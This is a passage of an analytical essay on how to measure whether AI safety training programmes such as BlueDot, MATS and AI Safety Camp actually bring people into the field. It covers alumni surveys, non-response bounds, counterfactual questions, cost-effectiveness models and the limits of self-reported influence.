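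A survey of entrants can put an upper limit on a programme's direct effect, though. If only 25 of the 100 entrants had attended, attending can't have brought in more than 25 of them. The group might still have influenced others indirectly, for instance if a member recommended a book to a roommate who never came to a meeting. Such surveys are therefore better at showing that a programme's direct effect on entry was small than that it was large.

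These surveys ask for more than attendance. Respondents who told Coefficient Giving that a university group had influenced them were judging what had mattered to them. Someone who went to two meetings and learned nothing would presumably have left the group out. That is an advantage over attendance records, but it means that the evidence for an effect depends entirely on how well people can judge what influenced them. The survey has no group of non-entrants against which to check those judgements.

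### The people who are missing

User surveys and open surveys also tend to miss people who left the field, as Coefficient Giving's survey did. Suppose a conference encourages 60 of 100 newcomers to stay, slightly discourages 10 who stay anyway, and drives the other 30 away. If a survey a year later reached only the 70 who stayed, and all of them answered, 60 of the 70, or 86%, would report a good effect, although the true figure was 60%.

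Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked how various influences had affected people's likelihood of staying engaged over the previous 12 months. For every influence, fewer than 15% of those who had interacted with it said it had made them less likely to stay engaged. The analysts warned that these shares could be too low for the same reason. They also noted that people may avoid things they expect to dislike, so good reviews from a programme's participants don't show that other people would like it as much.

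People who were put off at first contact are even harder to find, because they may never have joined a mailing list. The rejected applicants whom 80,000 Hours contacted in 2022 are only a partial exception, because they had been interested enough to apply.

Other people answer surveys but can't report an influence because they don't know about it. For the 2024 EA Survey, analysts read 1,196 accounts of how people first heard about effective altruism. They found active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group, in 31.2% of them. In another 24%, people came across material the movement had produced, and the remaining 44.8% involved neither. Hearing about the movement from a friend generally counted as neither. But if an advertisement or a student group had brought in the friend, outreach also helped bring in the respondent, who might not know that.

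## Following the alumni of training programmes

Training programmes have a list of everyone they admitted, which surveys of the field lack. Cohort tracking follows everyone on that list, including those who went into other work, so it can measure the share of participants who entered AI safety.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a web page about a fellowship in Cambridge, has testimonials from twelve fellows who took part between 2022 and 2025. One fellow credits ERA with a "big counterfactual impact" on a research project. But ERA has had at least 84 fellows, and twelve testimonials can't show how the others fared.

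### How cohort tracking works

Tracking starts with a baseline, usually taken from the application form. The programme notes what each person is doing when they apply, what experience they have and what they plan to do next. Months or years later, it finds out what they are doing by surveying them, looking them up online, or both.

Without a baseline, people who were already in the field look like recruits. If 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 50 of them did so before the programme, at most 30 entered afterwards. Even a good baseline records what people were doing more reliably than what they would have done next without the programme. AI Safety Camp, a research programme that began in 2018, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that people who seemed to make a big jump into the field after the camp might have done so without it, because the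 camp attracts people who are already interested.

Surveys can cover motives and plans, but only some alumni will answer. Searches can include those who don't, but they find only what people have made public, usually a job title and an employer.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the study with the clearest baseline. The course taught participants about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and encouraged them to work on it. It received 450 applications, offered places to 342 people and cost £440 per student.

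BlueDot's staff based the baseline on application forms, which gave each person's CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. They judged that 18 of the 342, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. In January 2024, about two years after people applied, they surveyed alumni. They also searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They concluded that 123 people were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

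The number working on AI safety had therefore risen by 105. BlueDot split these 105 people according to what they had written in their applications:

- Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. They either planned to do something else or had no career plan. BlueDot's staff compared these plans with what the people went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.
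- Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

According to the analysis, most of the 20 would not otherwise be in the field, but the write-up's conclusion counts all 20. This affects the estimated cost per extra person. At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000, which is about £7,500 per extra person if all 20 count, or about £13,700 if "most" means only 11. Dividing by all 105 people who entered the field would give about £1,400, but that assumes that none of them would have entered otherwise.

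The 20 who said they planned a different career probably meant it, because people applying for a course on AI alignment have an incentive to sound committed to it. But they were curious enough to apply, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then made AI a far more prominent subject. Some of the 20 might have changed their plans because of that, and BlueDot's before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of its course from the effects of everything else that happened in those two years.

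The 85 are harder to interpret, because wanting a job in AI safety is very different from getting one. Some of them might have given up or failed without the course, in which case it brought in more people than BlueDot claims. It would help to know how many participants with similar plans did not enter the field. If 100 had wanted to and 85 did, then people with such plans usually succeeded, perhaps even without help. If 250 had wanted to, success was much less certain, and the course could have made more of a difference. BlueDot doesn't give this number, although its application forms would show it.

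The 342 is also a count of offers. BlueDot Impact says that in 2022 it had no reliable record of who came to the sessions or did the reading. Some of the 342 may have attended once or never, and the 123 may include some of them, so the share among people who took the course could be higher or lower than 36%. BlueDot now records attendance and reading, so a study of a later course could at least exclude people who never attended.

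The 2022 course also seems to be unusual among BlueDot's courses. According to figures from 80,000 Hours, at most about 14% of everyone BlueDot has reached now works full-time in AI safety. Some of the others finished too recently to have changed careers, and the later courses may have admitted more people with only a casual interest. Applying the 36% to all of BlueDot's courses would give about 2,500 people instead of 1,000.

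### The MATS survey and the people who didn't answer

In 2024, MATS published an analysis of its alumni based on a survey. Seventy-two people responded, a response rate of 46%, and 56 of them (78%) were working on alignment. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, found MATS to be one of the most transparent. Only one other programme had published the response rate behind its results.

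The response rate implies that MATS had about 157 alumni to survey, of whom about 85 didn't answer. The share of all alumni working on alignment depends on what those 85 were doing:

| Share of the 85 working on alignment | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, the same as those who answered | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The top and bottom rows are called non-response bounds, the lowest and highest values the true share could take, whatever the non-respondents were doing. If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents with the outcome, the lower bound is *r* × *p* and the upper bound is *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). For MATS, the lower bound is 0.46 × 0.78, or 36%, and the upper bound is 0.36 + 0.54, or 90%.

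The gap between the bounds depends only on the response rate. If MATS had 100 times as many alumni and 46% of them answered, the gap would still be 54 points. Getting it down to 10 points would take a 90% response rate.

It is implausible that all 85 had left the field or that all 85 had stayed. The true share is probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about AI safety. But people with demanding jobs in the field also ignore surveys, so some of the 85 are probably still working in it.

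MATS also asked alumni about their publications. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These figures add up to 102%, so they can't be mutually exclusive answers from the same group.

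Combining "possibly" and "probably" makes the 78% hard to use. Suppose "possibly" means a 10% chance that the publication would not have happened, and "probably" means an 80% chance. Without MATS, we would then expect about 8% of the publications to be missing if everyone in the 78% had said "possibly", and about 62% if they had all said "probably". MATS could narrow this range by publishing the two answers separately, although the result would still depend on alumni being able to judge what they would have done otherwise.

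Kidd says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the deciding factor for every person it places. On that view, the answers about timing matter at least as much as the 78%. But those answers are about when a publication appeared, and someone could publish a paper six months earlier without starting their first job in the field any sooner.

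Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend, which Thomas-Walters thinks may be the most significant finding in the analysis. People motivated enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are also the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway. MATS might therefore be good at choosing people who would have succeeded regardless, and be counting their success as its own effect.

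The 30% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have taken part unpaid. When MATS asked some of those who had named low amounts to explain, they mentioned savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, and the housing, office space and food that MATS provided. Someone who would accept an unpaid place with free housing and an experienced mentor might not have managed months of research alone.

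The earlier survey was more useful for setting the stipend. After the survey, MATS cut the rate from $40 an hour to $30, which let it accept about 18 more people for its winter 2023–24 programme. MATS noted that alumni were answering with hindsight and that the survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because of the pay. But for this decision MATS mostly needed to know what pay people would accept, and alumni can probably judge that better than how their careers would have gone without MATS.

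More recent figures from MATS look similar. In its call for applications to the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In an earlier call, MATS had given the same 80% only for people who graduated before 2025, which is more informative because it excludes recent graduates who might still be looking for work. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated analysis of its impact.

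### Reaching more of the alumni

A programme can get everyone to answer a survey if it asks before they leave. In 2022, *ML Safety Scholars*, a summer course in machine learning safety, asked graduates to fill in an anonymous survey, then confirm in a separate survey, under their own names, that they had done so. They had to complete the named survey to receive their stipend. According to the *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, every graduate completed the anonymous one.

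This works only while the programme still has something to withhold from participants. At the end of a course, graduates can say what they learned and what they intend to do, but not what jobs they will have in two years. The organisers said the real test would be a later survey, which they planned for the following spring. A survey of graduates also leaves out anyone who dropped out of the course.

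Evaluators of government job-training schemes can sometimes use administrative records, which are a better option than asking participants whether they have jobs. *Survey Non-Response Bias in the Evaluation of the Ready to Work Partnership* (Klerman and Herr, 2022) describes a study of a US Department of Labor programme in which these records gave earnings and employment for almost the whole sample. AI safety programmes usually have no access to such records, and payroll data would not show whether an engineer at an AI company works on safety.

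The nearest substitute is to search online for the people who didn't answer. Suppose MATS had looked up its 85 missing alumni and found 50 working on alignment, 15 doing something else, and no useful information about the other 20. Between 106 and 126 of the 157 would then be working on alignment, which would narrow the bounds from 36–90% to 68–80%. MATS could also test the search on the 72 people who answered, by comparing what their public profiles suggested with their survey responses. If the search wrongly classified 10 of the 72, it would probably make similar mistakes with the other 85.

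ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes in the audit, runs eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for people with a technical background and another on governance and strategy (ML4Good, 2026). To reduce non-response in its own evaluation, it asks participants to commit in advance to completing surveys after the bootcamp. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application.

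In its reply to Thomas-Walters, ML4Good said the assessment gives the response rate and includes an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't answer. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about those people, the simplest being that they resemble those who responded. The assessment also gives a fully loaded cost per outcome, which includes overheads as well as the direct cost of running a bootcamp. Only one of the 17 audited programmes had published such a figure.

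ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the bootcamps took place. A programme that sees the survey answers first can pick whichever measure makes it look best. None of the 17 programmes had chosen their measures before a cohort began. ML4Good has not yet compared its alumni with rejected applicants, but says it aims to do so for its next cohort.

### What counts as an AI safety job

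Even if a programme reached all its alumni, it would still have to decide which of them work in AI safety. For example, a hypothetical fellowship might have ten alumni. Four are on safety teams at AI companies, and two are on other teams at the same companies. One tests AI models for a government, one does unpaid independent research, one is on another AI safety fellowship, and one works at a bank. Under a strict definition, only the four on safety teams and the government tester work in AI safety, which is 50% of the alumni. Including the independent researcher and the current fellow raises the share to 70%, and also including the two on other teams at AI companies raises it to 90%.

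Programmes' published figures use quite different definitions:

| Programme | Published share | What the alumni are doing | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 36% | Working roughly full-time on AI safety | How strong the signs of a safety motive had to be |
| BlueDot, more recent claim | 25% | Landing "impactful roles within six months" | Which roles are impactful |
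| LASR Labs | 90% | Have "gone on to work in AI safety/security" | Whether they still do |
| MATS, 2024 | 78% | Working on alignment | What the people who didn't answer are doing |
| MATS, 2026 | About 80% | Working directly in AI safety or security | How much of the security work is about AI risk |

Thomas-Walters found the LASR Labs figure only in recruitment posts, and found no definition, denominator or method for BlueDot's 25%. Ranking the programmes by these percentages would be misleading, because a programme that counts anyone who has ever worked in the field will look better than one that counts only current full-time work, even if their alumni have identical careers.

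Using one definition for several programmes would make them easier to compare. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* came close to this. It examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that Clay thought could lead directly to a job. MATS had the most profiles (218), followed by the AI governance organisation GovAI (118). Thomas-Walters dates Clay's work to January 2024, but that looks too early for 218 MATS profiles. MATS was then running only its fifth programme, with 63 people, and Clay could count only those who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn.

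Clay's preliminary estimate was that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract information from their profiles, then decided for himself who counted as working in AI safety. When readers asked how he had defined AI safety work, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He asked people to treat the figure as a rough indication.

The estimate matches what MATS reports, and it doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey. That is mildly reassuring, but both methods probably miss people who lose interest after a fellowship. Someone who goes into banking, for example, has little reason to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. The dataset also included people who were still on a fellowship, and if the 80% counted any of them, it would be inflated by people who hadn't got a job.

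Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A reader had asked about this because some of those jobs might involve making AI systems more powerful. Some people in AI safety think such work increases the danger and would count it as a loss. If the 30 were part of the 80%, leaving them out would reduce the figure to about 75%, and subtracting them as harms would reduce it further. A single placement figure doesn't show this disagreement, but programmes could avoid much of the problem by publishing how many alumni are in each type of role, so that readers could apply their own definitions.

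Clay's data are more reliable on the order in which people did things, since LinkedIn profiles usually include dates. He found that 139 of the 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 after, so about 13 had done both. Twenty percent of ERA's fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS's, so ERA seems to come earlier in people's careers. Clay notes that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes, so the number with an earlier fellowship is probably too low.

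These overlaps also show where double counting is most likely, because two programmes can both include the same person's job in their placement figures. Clay found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 between GovAI and ERA.

Clay thought it inefficient that 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. A reader replied that a fellowship is mostly a few months of funding and mentorship for someone changing careers, and that some people need six months instead of three. The dataset can't show whether the second fellowships were inefficient, because they look the same on a profile whether they gave someone necessary training or filled time while they looked for a job.

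### The effects that tracking misses

Tracking covers only the people a programme admitted, but some of its effects reach others through them. Marius Hobbhahn counts as one MATS alumnus working in AI safety. The people he hired at Apollo Research aren't counted unless they also went to MATS, although he has said that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. If about 10% of MATS's 446 fellows have co-founded start-ups, a placement figure leaves out the influence of around 45 founders on other people's careers. Crediting MATS with all the founders' employees would overstate its effect, because some of those employees would have worked on AI safety somewhere else.

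Programmes can also take time from people who never appear in their alumni figures. Ninety-five percent of the mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme said that taking on another participant would have reduced the time they had for their own projects. If a mentor's research slows down while two new researchers get started, alumni tracking will record only the new researchers.

BlueDot's comparison could also miss changed beliefs among the 219 participants who were neither in the field at the start of the 2022 course nor known to be in it two years later. One might be a civil servant who now takes AI risk seriously when advising ministers, and another might have decided that the arguments are weak. The comparison also counts no effect on the 18 who were already working on AI safety, even if the course led some of them to switch to a more useful problem.

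A survey could detect some of these changes by asking people what they believe and work on when they apply, and again later. Searching public profiles would rarely help, because people don't usually say on LinkedIn that they have changed their minds about alignment research.

It can also be hard to tell from a job title what someone is trying to achieve. An alumnus might take a job in a government procurement office because he wants stricter testing of the AI systems it buys, while his profile lists him only as a "policy adviser". A journalist might cover AI companies because a fellowship persuaded her that the risks are neglected. BlueDot looked for work motivated by AI safety, which is closer to what it wants to measure than job titles are. But its staff had to infer motives from what people had written, so they were more likely to recognise them in someone with a blog than in someone who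 works quietly inside a ministry.

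## Asking what would have happened otherwise

Evaluators can ask a programme's alumni where they would have gone without it. There are at least five ways to ask this, and the wording alone can change the answer from ten years of extra work to six months.

### One career, five answers

Suppose a software engineer, Ruth, finishes a fellowship and goes straight into an AI safety job. She expects to work in the field for ten years and leave on a fixed date, so starting later would have meant fewer years in the field. A year after she starts, an evaluator asks what difference the fellowship made.

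| Question | Ruth's answer | Extra years of AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Would you be working in AI safety now without it? | No | 10 |
| How likely is it that you would never have entered? | 30% | 3 |
| If you had entered anyway, how much later? | Two years | 2 |
| What would you have done instead? | Computer security, about a quarter as useful to AI safety | 3.3, combined with the two answers above |
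| Would something else have had the same effect? | Yes, another fellowship six months later | 0.5 |

Ruth's "no" is true, because she would still have been a year away from entering. But an evaluator who takes it to mean that the fellowship produced her whole career will credit it with all ten years. Her answer to the probability question, a 30% chance that she would never have entered, gives three years. Her answer to the timing question gives two years but doesn't account for that chance. Combining the two answers gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 years. Her next-best option, the security job, would have done a quarter as much good during those years, which reduces the figure to 3.3.

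The last question reminds Ruth that she had a place on a similar fellowship in the spring, which would almost certainly have led to the same kind of job. Her 30% was much too high because she hadn't thought of the other fellowship when she gave it. An evaluator should ask about substitutes before asking for a probability.

When many people answer, asking for a probability is better than asking for a yes or no. If 100 alumni each think there is a 30% chance that they would never have entered the field, we should expect the programme to have added 30 people. If they were asked only whether they would have entered eventually, all 100 would say yes, and the programme would seem to have added nobody. Vague words cause a similar problem, as when some MATS alumni said their publications "possibly" or "probably" depended on the programme.

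Nobody can check one person's estimate of 30%. Their next-best option is easier to check, since a job offer or a place on another course leaves a record. A programme can also ask applicants, before they know the outcome, what they will do if it rejects them. But Ruth can't say whether someone equally good would have taken her job, which is a question for her employer. Psychologists have also run experiments on how well people can judge what influenced them.

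### What nine successful people called counterfactual

For *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which she published in March 2026, Bergal asked nine people how they had come to their current work, and then which influences had been the most important or counterfactual. An influence can be important without being counterfactual. A computer science degree, for example, might be essential to someone's career even though field-builders had nothing to do with it and the person would have taken it anyway.

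Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest account of what he would otherwise have done. He came across LessWrong at 14 through Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, went to a summer camp called ESPR at 17 or 18, and made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could explore AI safety without being sure he wanted to do it for life. The adviser also connected him with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't had the initiative to contact.

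After graduating in 2020, Nanda came close to accepting a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street, and the pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing. He did a year of AI safety internships instead. He considers his research during the first internship fairly useless, but the year showed him that he could have a career in the field. He then took a job at Anthropic and found a mentor and a type of research that suited him. He says that from then on, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in AI safety.

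His next-best option is unusually clear because he had an offer. It is much harder to decide which influence to remove when imagining his life without field-building. His friends at Cambridge might still have got him to try an internship without the call, but he might never have booked the call without them. The pandemic probably mattered too, although it was not a programme that an evaluator would list.

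A question about what would have happened without an influence needs to specify the outcome, because different influences can affect different outcomes. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation, named three influences on his career. He thinks Harvard's AI safety group was probably necessary for him to seriously consider working in the field. He probably wouldn't have got his current job without a conversation with Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at one of the group's retreats. An internship at Redwood, which he did through MATS, was necessary for him to take a full-time position there. Kaufman credits the conversation only with getting him this particular job, and he might have joined another AI safety organisation without it.

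Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety had made her take the subject seriously about six months sooner. This led to a summer fellowship, and later to another at GovAI that helped her even more. Six months could understate the total effect if she would have missed those fellowships by starting later, or overstate it if she would have caught up by now.

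Bergal says the stories are "to some extent cherry-picked" and meant to give a flavour of the evidence, not to represent everyone who does this work. Two of the nine people work at Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the programmes they might mention. Because Bergal chose people whose work she valued, she would not have included someone who had the same phone call as Nanda but went into finance.

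Whom a study includes can change the result, even in a tiny inquiry. A data scientist who helped run an effective altruism group in Finland wanted to know what had convinced people who already had a background in machine learning to take AI safety seriously. She contacted people through the online chat for an AI safety course and got answers from three such people. They had first heard about AI safety in different places, but all three said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

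When she published this, a fourth person replied that she had contacted them too, and that they had read the book and thought well of it but hadn't mentioned it. She had left this person out because she understood that their interest in AI safety came before their work in machine learning. They had done a little academic AI before then, however, so a slightly looser definition of "background" would have changed the result from three out of three to three out of four. She offered to count them as another supporter of the book unless it hadn't really influenced them, which shows how easily a good opinion of a book can be counted as evidence of its influence. She also described the sample as anecdotal, and none of the three had said whether another book would have convinced them just as well.

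### Paying an assessor to ask the alumni

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few months, now usually online and part-time. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, its first eight editions had 251 participants. The organisers commissioned Arb Research, a research consultancy, to survey and interview alumni about the camp's impact. In January 2024, their appeal for donations, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, gave a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

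The organisers planned to spend $313,000 on a normal edition for about 160 people. At Arb's cost per new researcher, that would produce between 10 and 26 new researchers, or about 7–16% of participants. Stipends made up $185,000 of the budget. If the camp stopped paying them and still produced the same number of researchers, a cost of $30,000 each would fall to about $12,000, so decisions about stipends could account for the whole width of Arb's range. The organisers also ran the ninth edition as volunteers, and leaving out their time makes the camp look cheaper than it was.

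The bigger uncertainty is how many participants would have entered the field without the camp, since Arb itself warns about participants who were already interested in AI safety. If the $12,000 to $30,000 range counts everyone who moved into the field after the camp, and half of them would have done so anyway, the cost per additional researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000.

Arb also had ties to its client. A year later, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* listed Arb among the organisations that had grown out of conversations at the camp, and two of Arb's founders among the camp's alumni. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, said that Arb's Gavin Leech had deliberately stood back and put Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, in charge of the evaluation. Another member of Arb had taken part in early editions of the camp. Ellen thought this was enough reason to treat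 the report with some caution.

Readers disagreed about how much the payment mattered. The other organiser, Linda Linsefors, said they had asked for an honest evaluation and were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found, so Arb had little incentive to flatter them. One reader replied that people feel indebted to whoever pays them, and that other potential clients are also watching. That seems right, and choosing an evaluator with no connection to the camp would have removed only part of the problem. Publishing the full report helps more, because outsiders can check the reasoning.

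Oliver Habryka, who had considered the camp for a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, raised a different objection. He felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought the project leaders had become much weaker since. If he was right, even a perfect estimate of what the early camps achieved would be a poor guide to the results of the next camp, which donors were being asked to fund.

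In the discussions that followed, some alumni described what they might have done without the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, who joined Apollo Research after the sixth camp, said there was "a good chance" he would never have become an AI safety researcher without it. He also thought that no other formal programme at the time could have replaced it for him. He had given the camp €5,000, which suggests he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong about how the camp affected him. Ariel Gil, whose camp project became an organisation called the AI Standards Lab, guessed that he would otherwise have entered the field at least a year later and in a less neglected role.

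In the discussion about whether to fund the camp, Marius Hobbhahn said it had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, though less than MATS had. When Bergal later asked him what had mattered most, he named early contacts, personal grants, MATS, people who encouraged him to start Apollo, and the philanthropists who funded it. He didn't name the camp. Both answers can be true, but a survey by the camp would record an effect on Apollo's founder that an open question about his career would not reveal. Even a small effect could be good value, though. Hobbhahn guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, so if it had a tenth as much effect on him, it achieved five times as much per dollar.

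### Turning guesses into research years

Cost per researcher counts a professor who changes topic the same as a student who might one day finish a doctorate. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that ran ML Safety Scholars, published cost-effectiveness models designed to avoid this. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The work has to be as relevant to AI safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

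Other work counts for more or less than one unit. A professor's year counts as ten and an engineer's or doctoral student's as a tenth. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For each participant, the model calculates

role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

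over the next 60 years. It does this twice, once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit. The counterfactual guesses all go into the second calculation.

The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, which would mean 58 years of relevant research starting in two years. Without the programme, the students would do research with no relevance to AI safety. The programme therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total.

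Changing only the counterfactual gives very different results. The last column discounts future research by 20% a year, the rate that the Center uses in its full models:

| What the students would have done without the programme | Research years added, no discount | Research years added, 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant research | 11.6 | 0.57 |
| A 50% chance of the same relevant research | 5.8 | 0.29 |
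| The same research, starting two years later | 0.4 | 0.21 |

Without a discount, speeding up all ten students by two years is worth about a thirtieth as much as recruiting them. With the discount, it is worth more than a third as much, because the two extra years come first and count the most. The case for funding a programme that mainly accelerates people therefore depends heavily on how urgent the research is, which can't be determined from an alumni survey. The Center argues for a high discount because early work can shape a young field. It acknowledges that others think the most valuable safety research will need more advanced models than exist now, in which case later work could be worth more.

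Some of the results for real programmes, and for directly funding a scientist, look like this:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
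| One year's funding for a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event seems to do about 170 times as much good per dollar as paying a talented scientist. It cost about $15 per person, and many of the guests were professors, each of whom the model counts as ten scientists. The model assumes that the event made their future research very slightly more relevant to AI safety. Added up over many senior people's whole careers, that tiny change comes to 150 research years. The guest count was a rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes.

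The weakest input is the size of the small change in participants' research. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), for example, models the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition. It assumes that entrants spent half their research time on trojans and half on much less relevant topics before the competition, for an average relevance of 5.05. It then assumes that 2% of their research moved towards trojans afterwards, raising the average to 5.15. If the true shift was 1%, the lasting benefit halves, and if there was no shift, it disappears. Interviews could hardly detect a change this small, since someone who had moved 2% of their work to a new topic would reasonably say that nothing had changed.

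The Center got these figures by asking people with experience of the programmes which topics participants worked on before and after, then judging how relevant each topic was itself. It said the method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. It also calculated that two plausible views about relevance could lead to estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

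A reader asked where the guesses about changes of topic came from, and said the model was of little use to outsiders if it only reflected the intuitions of the people who ran the events. The reply was that comparisons between programmes depended less on those guesses, because the assumed changes differed by a factor of only about two, while costs per participant differed by a factor of about 20. But the real changes may differ by much more than the assumed ones. If a workshop changed 100 times as much research as a party, the ranking in the table would reverse.

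The model is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. The last set of adjustments, including the 20% discount, cut the estimates for both ML Safety Scholars and undergraduate stipends by a factor of about 50. Two people who disagree about the discount rate could therefore still agree that the stipends were better value. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether to fund students or professors, because students do most of their research much later.

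### Better ways to interview people

Evaluators of aid and government programmes have long had to judge effects without a comparison group, and have developed more careful interview methods than asking "would you have done this anyway?" Three of these methods could help here. No AI safety programme appears to have published an evaluation using any of them, although Arb's interviews and the camp's records resemble them in some ways.

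Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed around 2000, helps evaluators avoid crediting a programme with results that had other causes. The evaluator writes down each step by which the programme was supposed to produce its result, lists rival explanations, gathers evidence on both, and then investigates the weakest steps further. In BlueDot's case, the course was supposed to lead people to change their plans, then apply for AI safety jobs, then get them. A rival explanation for the 20 people who hadn't planned such a career is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Interviewers could ask each of the 20 when they changed their plans and look for applications or emails from that time. ChatGPT's release can't explain why someone began applying for AI safety jobs in the summer of 2022. The method can make it more or less plausible that the course contributed, but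 it doesn't estimate how many extra careers resulted.

Process tracing, a method from political science, reduces reliance on memory. Investigators look for evidence that one explanation would leave behind and another would not. Some evidence can rule an explanation out. If Ruth says a fellowship mentor recommended her for her job, but she received the offer before they met, her account is wrong. Other evidence, such as an email in which the employer says it is contacting her because the mentor recommended her, can strongly support an explanation.

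We can use probability to work out how much such an email should count. Suppose that, before searching, we think there is a 50% chance that the recommendation got Ruth the job. If it did, there is a 40% chance that we would find an email like that, and if it didn't, a 5% chance. Finding one raises the probability that the recommendation got her the job to about 89%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 39%, because many recommendations are made in conversation and leave no written record.

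AI Safety Camp has some of the records needed to judge what would have happened otherwise. They link projects that began at the camp to later grants, including $125,000 for the project that Bushnaq worked on. But the organisers had missed that grant until he told them about it. They had also missed some of the alumni at Apollo, where they eventually found six, including both founders. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that the camp had no effect. Even complete records would show how Ruth got her job but not whether the spring fellowship would have got her a similar one, so an interviewer would still have to ask about substitutes.

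The Qualitative Impact Protocol is meant to stop people from giving the answers they think a programme's staff want to hear. James Copestake and colleagues at the University of Bath developed it for aid projects. Independent interviewers ask people what has changed in their lives over a certain period and why, and neither the interviewers nor the respondents know which programme is being evaluated. An analyst who does know then sorts the explanations in the transcripts into those that name the programme, those that fit its intended effects without naming it, and those that point to something else. If many people say that a mentor helped them change career but nobody names the fellowship that supplied the mentor, their unprompted answers are still some evidence that the fellowship helped.

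This would address a clear weakness in Coefficient Giving's surveys, whose respondents knew which funder was asking. It would also have helped with Hobbhahn, who credited the camp only when the camp was the subject. But AI safety is a small field, and a MATS graduate whom a stranger asks about the last three years of her career may well guess that MATS is paying for the interview. Interviewing alumni of several programmes, along with people who attended none, would make the sponsor harder to guess. Hiding the sponsor's name only removes a reason to flatter it, so respondents could still misremember what happened or misjudge what they would otherwise have done.

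## Experiments on how well people know what influenced them

Nobody can check a researcher's explanation of what brought her into AI safety, because nobody knows the true cause for certain. Psychologists avoid this problem by supplying the influence themselves. They expose some people to it and not others, measure the difference it makes, and then ask people what affected them.

### Crediting the plausible cause

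*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many such experiments and added several new ones. In one, 81 psychology students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the prompting raised the share who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

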